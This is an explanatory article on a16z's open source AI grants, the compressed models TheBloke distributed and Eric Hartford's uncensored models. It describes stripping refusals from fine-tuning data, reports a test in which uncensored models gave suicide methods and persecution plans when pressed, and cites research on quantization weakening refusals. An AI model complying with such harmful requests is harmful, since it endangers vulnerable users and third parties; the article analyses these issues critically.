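# The a16z Open Source AI Grant Program

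## The grant program and the developers it funded

The a16z Open Source AI Grant program funds independent developers of freely available artificial intelligence (AI) models and tools. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm usually known as a16z, launched the program in August 2023 and announced further recipients in December 2023 and June 2025. Venture capital firms normally buy shares in young companies, but a16z takes no shares under this program. It has made 23 awards, mostly to individuals and small teams, and at least two of the funded projects have since become companies in which a16z invested.

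Much of the funded work starts from a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it is called a base model, and it can continue a passage but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Developers change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In instruction tuning, a common kind of fine-tuning, the dataset pairs requests with suitable answers, and the model learns to respond as an assistant. Commercial developers also train their assistants to refuse some requests. Some independent developers fine-tune models to refuse rarely and call them uncensored models.

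A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training, often many billions of them. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify, whether or not the training data and code are also public. a16z prefers the term open source AI, which mostly covers open-weight models and the free software around them. Large models need expensive hardware, so developers often use quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. This lets the model fit on a smaller machine but makes it somewhat less accurate. Even with open weights, a model remains largely a black box, meaning that people can see its outputs but can't explain how it arrives at them. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside.

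### What a16z offered

Two a16z staff members, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023), announced the program on 30 August 2023 in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*. They wrote that hundreds of small teams and individuals were making open models more useful but often lacked the means to finish or maintain their projects. They thought this problem was worse in AI than in other infrastructure software, because even fine-tuning takes a lot of time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, and open models were getting larger. They wanted to support work such as instruction-tuning base models, adapting models to low-powered machines, building tools for inference (the running of a trained model) and research on security. They also listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs", without further comment.

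At least some of the projects did face a resource gap. In *Building the Future*, a 2024 article for the rival venture firm Sequoia Capital, Balkansky and Reeder described the costs of vLLM, an inference project at the University of California, Berkeley that became one of a16z's first grantees. Each code change needed testing on several types of GPU, at $10 per test, and the bills were outgrowing academic funding, grants and donations. Ion Stoica, who leads the Berkeley lab, said the financial pressure on open source projects was at least ten times what it had been before language models.

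a16z funded developers through grants rather than investments or SAFE notes. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) gives an investor the right to receive shares later, usually when the company next raises capital. A grant gives the funder no right to shares, and Bornstein and Radovanovic said it would free developers from "the pressure to generate financial returns".

The fullest account of the terms comes from one recipient, Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who makes uncensored models. He told 404 Media, in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, that a16z had paid for the computing his Dolphin model required and had no control over the project. The only condition was that a16z could decide, when the model came out, whether he should thank the firm in the release. The firm also planned a dinner where grantees could meet, "in hopes that some startup ideas may spark".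 Other recipients seem to have had different arrangements. vLLM's *Sponsors* page lists a16z among the cash donors, separately from the companies that lend computers, and the developer known as oobabooga wrote that the grant would pay for working time.

Neither a16z nor any of these recipients has given a figure for the size of the grants. AI Grant, a similar program that the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross founded in 2017, offers $5,000 to $50,000 in cash or computing time, without conditions, on its *grants for open source projects* page. A 2023 version of the site gives a range of $10,000 to $100,000. The two programs funded related hobbyist software. One AI Grant award went to work on GGUF, a file format that TheBloke, an a16z grantee, used for compressed models. Friedman and Gross were also more open about the commercial side, listing the grants on the 2023 page alongside an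 offer to invest $250,000 in startups through a SAFE.

### The first round: fine-tuners and the tools they used

The first round had eight awards. *Import AI 339* (Clark, 2023), a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reproduced a16z's description of each project, and six of the recipients have confirmed their grants themselves. Hartford is one. Another is TheBloke, who quantized other people's models so that they would run on home computers and credited a16z's support in *Openhermes 2.5 Mistral 7B 16K* and on other model pages. Oobabooga makes text-generation-webui, a free program for using a model on one's own machine through a browser window, and thanked the firm for "a generous grant" in *Acknowledge a16z support*, an addition to the program's documentation. Jon Durbin and a pseudonymous developer called Teknium, who both fine-tuned models on machine-written data, also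 thanked the firm.

The vLLM team did the same in August 2023. vLLM reduces the memory wasted when a model serves many users at once. While a model writes a reply, it stores the results of earlier calculations for reuse, and with many users these results take up a lot of memory. The Berkeley students Woosuk Kwon and Zhuohan Li borrowed a technique from operating systems, which break a program's memory into small blocks and put them wherever there is room. Their version, PagedAttention, wastes much less space, so the same hardware can serve more people.

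There is less evidence for the last two recipients. Jeremy Howard and the group Nous Research seem to match a16z's remaining descriptions, "fine-tuning foundation models for vertical applications" (adapting general models to particular industries) and the development of new fine-tuned models. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning online, and in 2018 he and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT, an early demonstration that a language model could learn a specific task from fairly little extra data. He had since come to doubt the method. In an interview for Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning*, he argued that developers should mix instructions and other specialised material into training from the start, because a model that learns them in a later stage tends to lose earlier abilities.

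Most of the other fine-tuners in this round were working on a different problem, the shortage of good training examples. Synthetic data, meaning examples generated by a model, offered a cheap way around it. Durbin's description on PyPI's *airoboros* page explains how his program Airoboros produces them. The user supplies a list of topics or has the program generate one. The program then sends prompts to a stronger model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or the cheaper GPT-3.5, which returns instructions and answers. Separate modules, which Durbin calls instructors, request particular kinds of material, such as reasoning problems, role play or code. A similarity check compares new instructions with earlier ones. The user can then fine-tune a smaller open model, such as Meta's Llama 2, on the finished dataset. Durbin took the idea from a research method called Self-Instruct but dropped the human-written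 examples that method starts with.

Durbin wanted to avoid relying on large commercial models, which he considered too expensive for individuals and small businesses, and which their owners could restrict or alter without warning. He thought smaller models could come fairly close to them on specific tasks, given good enough data. He therefore proposed training many small add-ons for a single base model, each on the output of one instructor, and sending every request to the most suitable add-on. Volunteers could also contribute add-ons. But the training examples came largely from OpenAI's models, and Durbin listed removing that dependence as work in progress.

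The Hermes models were also trained on output from OpenAI's models. Teknium built the first OpenHermes from 242,000 examples, most of them generated by GPT-4 and some taken from Durbin's Airoboros data. According to the *OpenHermes 7B* page on Hugging Face, the mix was the same as for Nous Research's own Nous-Hermes model except for two private datasets. Teknium also filtered out examples in which OpenAI's models had refused a request or added a disclaimer. This left the model fewer refusals to imitate, so Teknium's project, like Hartford's in the same round, was relevant to "removing censorship".

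Teknium used 900,000 examples for the next version. *OpenHermes 2* reports an average of 51.4 across four groups of tests, against 48.5 for a Nous-Hermes model nearly twice the size. That is a good result for a small model, but the data may not explain all of it, because Teknium had also changed the base model from Llama 2 to one by the French company Mistral. In *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) wrote that both Hermes series had "an excellent reputation" and that Teknium had now released the full training data for the latest one, more than a million examples. He named Teknium as the developer behind both series. If he is right, two of the eight awards supported closely related work.

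The recipients' projects fitted together in other ways. TheBloke compressed OpenHermes 2 for home use. Durbin wrote a version of his server that ran on vLLM. 404 Media's reporter tried Hartford's model in oobabooga's interface. For a small outlay, a16z had supported most of the steps a hobbyist would take to turn a published base model into a working private chatbot.

### From shared tools to benchmarks and experimenters

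The second round, on 13 December 2023, moved away from individual chat models. Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) wrote in *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants* that it focused on tools for training, hosting and evaluating language models, and on visual AI. Two summaries of the announcement, *Boosting Open Source AI* and Best of AI's *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants*, list the same seven recipients.

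Common Crawl maintains a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training text. Wing Lian's Axolotl is a fine-tuning framework that Teknium had used for OpenHermes 2. SkyPilot lets developers run AI jobs on several cloud providers. The LMSYS team of Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ying Sheng had built Vicuna, an open chatbot; FastChat, software for running such models; and Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers. Haotian Liu's LLaVA is an open model that handles images and text. Deforum makes AI animation software and has a community of artists. The seventh recipient, a programmer known as Lucidrains, writes open versions of AI models that others have described in research papers.

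One Berkeley lab and its alumni built a good part of the infrastructure that a16z funded. Vicuna, Chatbot Arena and vLLM all came out of the lab, and Chiang and Kwon had worked together on SkyPilot. Zheng and Sheng were funded again in the third round, for SGLang, another system for running language models at high speed.

Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) announced the third round on 26 June 2025 in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*. Two other infrastructure projects joined SGLang. Jaret Burkett, who works under the name Ostris, makes tools for training image models on consumer hardware, and Timothy Jaeryang Baek's Open WebUI lets organisations run a chat system on their own computers, offline if they wish. But the emphasis had shifted to testing what the most advanced models could do. John Yang, Carlos E. Jimenez and Alexander Wettig received a grant for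 SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can resolve real problems from software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and for SWE-Agent, a program that attempts such tasks. Greg Kamradt received a grant for the ARC Prize, a competition built on reasoning puzzles that a model cannot solve from memory. Radovanovic and Bornstein argued that models had outgrown many older tests.

The last three recipients were the oddest fit for an open source program. Andy Ayrey runs truth_terminal, a partly autonomous chatbot with its own social media account. Pliny, a pseudonym, specializes in prompts that get models past their makers' restrictions. Janus, also a pseudonym, explores how models behave in long and strange conversations. Radovanovic and Bornstein justified these grants by saying that such experiments reveal unexpected capabilities and raise questions about how AI interacts with the "real"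 world. That is a reasonable argument for exploratory research, because company testers may never try what a curious outsider with time will try. But it has little to do with open source. The three project descriptions mention no software or weights that others could reuse, and anyone can do this kind of probing on a closed commercial model. By 2025, what the funded projects had in common was that they took place "outside of the major labs", as Radovanovic and Bornstein put it.

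No fourth round seems to have followed by December 2026.

### Grantees that became companies

Chatbot Arena was one of the funded projects that grew into a large business. Chiang and his colleague Anastasios Angelopoulos ran the site on free credits and donations, and they hesitated to accept more than credits from the companies whose models they ranked because they feared compromising their independence. In May 2025, seventeen months after the LMSYS grant, the project raised $100 million as LMArena. The press release, Venture Capital Access Online's *LMArena Secures $100M in Seed Funding* (2025), names a16z and the University of California's investment office as leaders of the round, and Verdict, citing Bloomberg, put the company's value at $600 million. The company raised another $150 million on 6 January 2026. a16z took part in that round but did not lead it, and the valuation reached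 $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the company's lawyers. The company now calls itself Arena. a16z's *Investing in LMArena* acknowledges the difficulty that had worried the founders, listing "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among the challenges ahead.

The maintainers of vLLM, including Kwon, launched Inferact on 22 January 2026. The venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led a $150 million seed round that valued the startup at $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). The founders plan to sell a commercial inference engine and to put money and staff into vLLM, the free one. By the launch, vLLM had more than 2,000 contributors and was running on at least 400,000 GPUs at any moment, by a16z's count.

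Among the other grantees, Howard started Answer.AI, whose first project, Willison reported, was a system for training a large model on a desktop computer with two gaming GPUs. Durbin became the main contributor to the chutes.ai project, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Airoboros* entry. Nous Research, which grew the most, began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who had met online. Schwartz (2025) reported in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* that it raised about $20 million in seed funding before the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm supplied nearly all of a $50 million round in April 2025. In October 2026 the company raised $90 million for a business version of its Hermes agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Dina (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*,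 put the valuation at $1.5 billion.

### Patronage or early access

The program could be seen as patronage, with a wealthy firm paying for public goods that benefit it no more than anyone else, or as a cheap way to meet founders before they have a company to sell shares in. The terms support the first reading. The grants gave a16z no equity and, according to Hartford, no control. Many of the recipients were also poor prospects for an investor. Common Crawl is a nonprofit archive, and a pseudonymous programmer who reimplements research papers is unlikely to produce a large return.

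But a16z could benefit from knowing the developers without a contract. Startup ideas were one purpose of the dinner Hartford described. On 5 October 2023, five weeks after the program's launch, Kwon and Li (2023) presented *First Meetup @ SF* to vLLM users at a16z's San Francisco office and thanked the firm for the venue and the grant. In *Investing in Inferact*, Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026) recalled that meetup, added that the vLLM team had received the program's first grant, and called the firm's investment "especially close to our hearts". Bornstein had also co-written the announcement of the grants.

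It is hard to tell how much the relationship mattered. By 2025 both Chatbot Arena and vLLM were famous in the industry, and a firm of a16z's size would have wanted to invest in them anyway. Sequoia gave no-strings fellowships to both teams in 2024, and its partners said they did so because the software was important to companies they had already invested in. The same could be true of a16z, which also backs many companies that run on open models. Yet *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* does not list Sequoia among LMArena's investors, so supporting a project early does not by itself lead to a stake in the company.

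The case of Nous Research supports the same conclusion. a16z was on friendly terms with the group, and in September 2024 Anjney Midha, a general partner, interviewed two of its researchers for the firm's podcast. *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024) praised the Hermes models in its introduction as "neutral" and free of guardrails. But Schwartz and Dina do not name a16z as an investor in any of the company's funding rounds, though their lists are partial and may omit a small stake. If a16z meant the grants mainly as a route to deals, it seems to have had no leading part in one of the most valuable companies to come out of them.

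## TheBloke and compressed models for home computers

TheBloke, the first-round grantee who compressed models for home computers, is Tom Jobbins. He was active during 2023 and January 2024. When someone released a new model, he compressed it by quantization at several levels of precision and uploaded the files, with instructions for running them, to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

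The demand for such files grew out of llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023. Willison (2026) credits it with letting people run a language model on consumer hardware, in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*. Gerganov's first aim was to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook, and he warned users that he had written the program in an evening. Users could convert models for it themselves, but they had to download the full-size original first.

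TheBloke's page for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, *Llama-2-7B-GGUF*, listed twelve compressed files, with the size of each, the memory it needs and his opinion of its quality. He also gave commands for several programs. He credited the a16z grant, asked for donations through Patreon and Ko-fi, promised donors priority support, and wrote that he would love to spend more time on the work.

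### How quantization works

Developers usually publish a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number and keeps a scale, a shared multiplier that turns the whole numbers back into approximate weights. Four bits can represent 16 values, such as the whole numbers from -8 to 7.

Suppose four weights are 0.12, -0.33, 0.70 and -0.08. With a scale of 0.1, the largest becomes 7, which just fits. The program divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores 1, -3, 7 and -1. When the model runs, the program multiplies these by 0.1 and gets 0.1, -0.3, 0.7 and -0.1, each within 0.03 of the original weight.

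One scale for the whole model would work badly. If a fifth weight were 7.0, the scale would have to rise to 1.0, and three of the four weights above would round to zero. Quantization programs therefore divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that an unusually large weight affects only its own block. Q4_0, an early 4-bit scheme in llama.cpp, uses blocks of 32 weights and a 16-bit scale per block. Each block takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

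Llama 2 7B has 6.74 billion parameters. They take up about 13.5 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and about 3.8 GB at 4.5 bits each (6.74 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes). TheBloke's Q4_0 file is 3.83 GB, slightly more because llama.cpp keeps a few parts of the model at higher precision.

Later schemes with a K in their names compress the scales too. Q4_K groups eight blocks of 32 weights and gives each block a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, which is an offset for blocks whose weights are not centred on zero. It still averages 4.5 bits per weight. TheBloke recommended Q4_K_M, a mixture that stores some layers more precisely. The compressed model fits on a laptop with 8 GB of memory if little else is running.

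| File for Llama 2 7B | Size | Memory needed without a GPU | TheBloke's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 2.83 GB | 5.33 GB | significant loss |
| Q4_0 | 3.83 GB | 6.33 GB | very high loss, outdated |
| Q4_K_M | 4.08 GB | 6.58 GB | balanced, recommended |
| Q5_K_M | 4.78 GB | 7.28 GB | very low loss, recommended |
| Q8_0 | 7.16 GB | 9.66 GB | extremely low loss, but too large |

These files use GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights and the information a program needs to run the model. The llama.cpp team introduced it on 21 August 2023 to replace an older format, GGML. GGUF can store weights at many levels of precision, so a user can't tell from the format's name alone how much precision a model has lost.

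GPTQ and AWQ, which also appear in the names of TheBloke's files, are quantization methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. GPTQ rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) finds the weights that most affect the model's calculations on the sample and rescales them so that rounding causes less error. In *Llama 2 7B Chat GPTQ*, TheBloke offered GPTQ and AWQ files for GPUs, and GGUF files for splitting the work between a GPU and the computer's main processor.

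### What compression costs in quality

TheBloke's ratings were opinions, given without test scores. Engineers have since offered some numbers. At a 2026 panel summarised in AI Engineer's *Compression at the Edge* (2026), Asma Beevi of the chipmaker NVIDIA said her team aimed to lose less than 1% of accuracy when it compressed a model to four bits. Daniel Han of Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, described shrinking the model GLM 5.2 from 1.5 TB to 250 GB by storing most layers at one or two bits. He said it kept 76% of its accuracy but didn't name the test. A large model therefore seems to lose little accuracy at four bits but can lose a lot at one or two. Beevi added that models below about 20 billion parameters may need further training to recover, and a 7-billion-parameter model is well below that size.

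An average score can also hide changes. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues in which quantized models gave different answers to individual questions while their overall accuracy stayed flat. Han suggested comparing the probabilities that the original and compressed models assign to each possible next word. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all words of P × log(P/Q), where P is the original model's probability for a word and Q is the compressed model's. If the original gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the compressed model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.037. Both models still give the same word the highest probability, so an accuracy test might find no difference.

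### How much depended on one person

In *theBloke's Impact* (September 2023), another hobbyist, maddes8cht, called TheBloke the "unofficial go-to resource" for quantized models. He praised TheBloke's speed and documentation, and wrote that no one else offered a complete set of versions for every available model. An undated profile, *'TheBloke' at Huggingface?*, gives the total as 3,821 models. That figure probably counts repositories (the folders in which Hugging Face stores models), and TheBloke often made separate ones for the GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ versions of the same model, so the number of distinct models was much smaller.

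TheBloke's download counts were high for a hobbyist. A list by lallesx, in *TheBlokes Base Llama 2 GGUF's*, gives undated figures of 143,000 downloads for the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 41,700 for the base model. Hugging Face displays these figures by month, and in 2026 the base model's was about 17,000, still a lot for a model from 2023. But *The ATOM Report* (2026) warns that automated systems and repeated downloads inflate such counts, especially for small models.

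Nobody seems to have published TheBloke's share of the quantized models then in use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, an analysis of Hugging Face's download records from 2020 to 2025. It counts only downloads within a year of a model's creation, to exclude old models that software fetches automatically. TheBloke is not among its ten most downloaded developers, and the tenth had 2.3% of the downloads counted, so he had at most that share. He could still have accounted for most downloads of quantized models, because these made up only 1.1% of 2023 downloads in its sample of popular models.

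Conversion did not require rare skills or original research, so others could have done much of TheBloke's work, but more slowly and less completely. maddes8cht started quantizing models himself because requests to TheBloke were taking longer and the Falcon models he cared about were getting little attention. When HR1777 asked for a compressed model in *GGUF version Please*, a volunteer began the reply with "I'm not TheBloke" and offered to make one. But the volunteer had a slow connection and hardware that couldn't produce the version HR1777 wanted. TheBloke then released his own GGUF versions.

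The grant mattered less than TheBloke's own work. He had already been converting models for months when maddes8cht wrote, six days after a16z announced the grant. The money may have let him convert more models or keep going longer, but no record shows what he would have done without it. His newest repositories date from 31 January 2024, five months after the announcement, and he doesn't seem to have explained why he stopped. If a16z hoped the grant would keep the project going in the long run, it did not.

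### Who supplies compressed models now

Others soon filled the gap. bartowski, a research engineer at the AI company Arcee, became the official model curator for LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Radermacher, whose account is mradermacher, takes requests and focuses on older, obscure or very large models. TensorBlock, a small company, has published 4,947 models, more than TheBloke's reported total.

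The new suppliers could react quickly. According to a post by the Hugging Face user fdaudens, other developers published more than 550 versions of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 models in the week after their release in January 2025. These versions had 2.5 million downloads, nearly five times as many as the originals, and the most popular was one of bartowski's GGUF conversions.

Quantized models rose to 12.2% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample in 2025, eleven times their share in TheBloke's main year. LM Studio's community account alone had 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. By then, this one company's account had a larger share of the whole site than TheBloke could have had. Together with mlx-community and comfy, which also repackage models, it had more than 22%, though many of comfy's files are for making images and video.

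By 2026 much of the work had moved into companies. NVIDIA compresses its own models, and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in a 4-bit format. Ollama, another program for running models locally, tests different versions of a model and chooses a default for its users. Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. The work may have moved partly because newer models are harder to compress well. Han described models that passed early tests after quantization but produced gibberish on long texts. Beevi said her team can convert even a very large model in a couple of hours, but that checking the result takes longer. A volunteer who converts every model within hours of its release can't do much checking.

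### Copies beyond recall

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep, change and republish them. Meta asked people to accept a licence before they downloaded Llama 2. But *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) points out that a third party who reposts a model need not ask users to log in.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. One of them, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but other people's copies remain in circulation. The totals are approximate because the researchers had GPT-5 classify the models and did not check a sample by hand.

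Many of these copies may have few users. Sokhansanj found that nearly half of the uncensored repositories in his data held quantized models, but these had only 10% of the downloads. The 10% figure is probably too low, because he identified quantized models from incomplete labels, and mradermacher, which specialises in GGUF files, had 21.5% of all the downloads he tracked.

Nobody can remotely switch off a model on a private computer either. For *Silent Brothers*, the security firm SentinelLABS and its partner Censys scanned the internet for 293 days and found about 175,000 machines running Ollama that strangers could reach. The machines were in 130 countries, and many were on home or telecom networks. The scan could not detect private installations, so the true number of users is higher.

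TheBloke greatly increased the number of people who could run models such as Llama 2, including people who would misuse them. He did not create this problem, since Meta could not recall Llama 2 once it had published the original weights, and a determined user with a good GPU never needed his files.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Compressed models need upkeep because the software that runs them changes. In December 2024, bartowski warned in *Old mixtral model quants may be broken!* (2024) that a change to llama.cpp might stop older compressed versions of Mistral's Mixtral model from working. He offered to remake any that failed. TheBloke had been inactive for ten months, so his users had to rely on someone else's goodwill for replacements. The file format had already changed once, when llama.cpp dropped GGML.

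Even with attentive maintainers, a user may not know which part of the system caused a problem. Willison quotes a March 2026 comment by Gerganov that local models depend on a long chain of components from different developers, and that the result is probably "still broken in some subtle way". At the 2026 panel, an audience member asked where to find full test results for modified models, and the moderator said no comprehensive resource existed.

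SentinelLABS was also concerned that so many of the exposed Ollama machines used the same formats. Of the quantizations on these machines, 72% were in 4-bit formats, and 48% of the machines had Q4_K_M. A flaw in how programs handle Q4_K_M could affect all the machines that use it at once. Researchers have shown that a model can look safe at full precision and become unsafe after quantization, so users have to trust both the original developer and whoever converted the model.

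Concentration has one advantage for safety. If three accounts make half of the compressed copies, better testing or clearer warnings from those three would reach a large share of users.

### Whether compression weakens refusals

Quantization could also accidentally change a model's safety behaviour. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests alters its weights, sometimes only slightly, and rounding them could undo part of that change. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) summarises research by Kharinaev and colleagues in which some quantized models returned to unsafe behaviour but still predicted text well, so checking only the quality of their writing would have missed the problem.

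*Silent Alarm* (2026) cites evidence that compression can lower or raise a model's refusal rate, and that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves or improves its trustworthiness. The effect seems to depend heavily on the compression method. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* reports a 2026 audit by Kadadekar in which GPTQ, AWQ and 2- or 3-bit GGUF versions changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points, while no Q4_K_M version changed them by more than 3.

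This is fairly reassuring for people who followed TheBloke's advice, since Q4_K_M was one of the versions he recommended. It is less reassuring for those who used his GPTQ and AWQ files. However, the audit did not test his files specifically. None of the earlier studies compared quantization with other, equally large changes to the weights, so they couldn't show whether quantization harms refusals more than any other small change would.

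### Privacy, cost and outside research

For most users, the benefits are more immediate than these risks. A model on a home computer can answer questions about someone's health or finances without sending the questions to a company. Merve Noyan of Hugging Face told the 2026 panel that she expected this need for privacy to drive further work on small devices. Parth Sareen of Ollama said he became interested in local models as a student with little money who wanted to run AI for free. Noyan also described companies saving millions by replacing large models with small specialised ones, but she named no company and gave no breakdown.

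Independent researchers also benefit. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five originals on a single rented machine, using llama.cpp for the GGUF files. Studies of whether compression weakens refusals need the model's weights, which companies do not provide if they offer the model only through a website. SentinelLABS, though concerned about unmanaged machines, acknowledged that open weights allow research and flexibility that hosted services "cannot match".

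## Eric Hartford and models trained not to refuse

TheBloke also compressed models for Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who received a grant in the same round. In 2023 Hartford released several uncensored chat models, most of them altered versions of the open model WizardLM. His May 2023 blog essay *Uncensored Models* explains how and why he made them. a16z sponsored his next project, Dolphin.

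### Where refusals come from

In 2023 many independent developers took their instruction-tuning examples from ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT declines some requests, the examples included refusals, and a model trained on them learned when to refuse and how to word the refusal. Hartford called this "alignment", his term for any training that makes a model decline requests or favour certain values.

Some of the refusals were plainly mistakes. In one example Hartford gave from the WizardLM data, the user pretends to be a spy and wants to hide a short message in a list of quotations about success. The task is a harmless word puzzle, but the recorded answer was a refusal to assist with espionage. Hartford removed as many refusals as he could find, along with answers he considered biased, and trained the model on the rest.

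Dolphin was a larger project. Microsoft researchers had trained a model called Orca on detailed explanations written by GPT-4, and Hartford doubted that the company would publish the data. *Dolphin*, his announcement of the project, describes an open imitation built from about 1 million GPT-4 answers and 3.5 million GPT-3.5 answers, again without the refusals. He thanked Teknium, TheBloke and Wing Lian, who also received a16z grants. He credited chirper.ai with financial sponsorship and did not mention a16z, so the dataset was probably finished before the grant.

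The first Dolphin model with 13 billion parameters "was a flop", Hartford wrote in a post that Bored Reading republished. For the next version, he decided to buy hardware instead of renting it and planned eight servers with 64 GPUs in total. He wanted to keep using the servers after Dolphin, so a16z's money may have supported more than one model.

### The case for uncensored models

Hartford called it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous requests, and considered OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes. But he thought people should also be able to get a model without such alignment.

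Hartford argued that a model on his own computer should do what he wanted, as his toaster, car and knife did. He also argued that no single set of values is correct. ChatGPT was a black box, he wrote, but it appeared to follow American popular culture and law and to have a liberal political bias. He thought Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved a model of their own. He also listed legitimate uses that refusals obstruct, such as writing a novel with murderous characters, erotic role play between a consenting adult and a machine, and plain curiosity.

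That September, he also told 404 Media that the information was "already in the base model", so he was not adding anything dangerous. He said safeguards belonged in a separate layer that whoever ran the service could choose, so a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could start from the same model and give it different rules. On the Hugging Face page for *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, he told users that they were responsible for anything they did with the model, as they would be with a knife, gun, lighter or car.

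### The 404 Media test

A 404 Media reporter compared ChatGPT with two of Hartford's models, dolphin-llama2-7b and WizardLM-7B-Uncensored. The published questions were about suicide methods, a plan to round up Jews in the United States, and why some races supposedly have lower IQs. ChatGPT declined to answer any of them.

Hartford's models sometimes produced warnings or objections. Dolphin responded to the suicide question with a warning and a hotline number, and gave methods only when the reporter insisted. Its first answer to the question about Jews explained what was wrong with the question, but when pressed it discussed which government agencies would need to cooperate. WizardLM answered that question with a plan for removing undocumented immigrants. On race and IQ, WizardLM's answer described the subject as controversial but added that some evidence might support the claim, while Dolphin's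 answer rejected the premise as unscientific.

The test showed that a persistent user could get answers from Dolphin that ChatGPT had refused to give. It could not show how often this would happen, because a reporter chose a few provocative questions and did not publish every model's answer to each. The reporter also did not test the Llama models without Hartford's changes, a comparison that would have helped separate the effect of his filtering from that of the base model.

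Later researchers ran larger tests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used 55 prompts and found a similar gap, 69% compared with 23%. Both tests support 404 Media's general finding, though a model that complies with a request may still give a wrong or useless answer.

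404 Media also quoted Abeba Birhane, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation who studies racist and sexist bias in training data. She said that outsiders can at least inspect open datasets, even bad ones such as LAION-5B, a collection of images and captions, whereas with OpenAI "it's difficult to know". She was arguing for open data, not for removing refusals. Her argument applies in part to Hartford's work, since he published the Dolphin dataset but could not release the data used to train Meta's Llama models.

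### Ownership and neutral models

The ownership argument works well when the output affects only the owner. Refusing to solve the spy puzzle protected nobody, and a novelist needs no permission to write a violent scene. The argument works less well for a scam call or malware, which the owner intends to use on someone else. A right to alter one's own model also does not imply that anyone should publish altered models for strangers or pay for the work.

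Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, makes a more political version of the argument. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, he objected that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable. He feared that limiting unrestricted models to the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". This is a good reason to want many developers with different rules, but a weaker reason to want models with no rules about weapons or fraud, since most political factions agree on those.

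Hartford's appeal to diversity has the same weakness. Democrats and Republicans may want different answers about abortion, but it is hard to think of a large community that needs a chatbot to help a suicidal person die. A developer could remove political slant and keep the refusals that protect people from serious harm, but Hartford's filter removed both.

A model that rarely refuses can still take a side. In the 404 Media test, Hartford's two models gave conflicting answers about race and IQ. One reader of his essay asked how Hartford could recognise a biased answer automatically, and whether he would replace one bias with another.

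### When the host adds no safeguards

A layered design can work for a website or company that keeps the model on its own servers. The host can screen requests and answers with a second model, and users can't remove the screen because they have no access to the weights. The design does not restrict someone who downloads Dolphin to a private computer, because that person is also the host and decides which safeguards, if any, to install.

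Commercial hosts do not always add effective safeguards. Lin and colleagues traced two models offered by Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, to the Dolphin family. The service had renamed the models, which hid their origin. It banned role play involving child sexual abuse and had begun removing offending prompts, but some users found ways around the ban. Safety then depended on the host, which had a commercial interest in permissive models.

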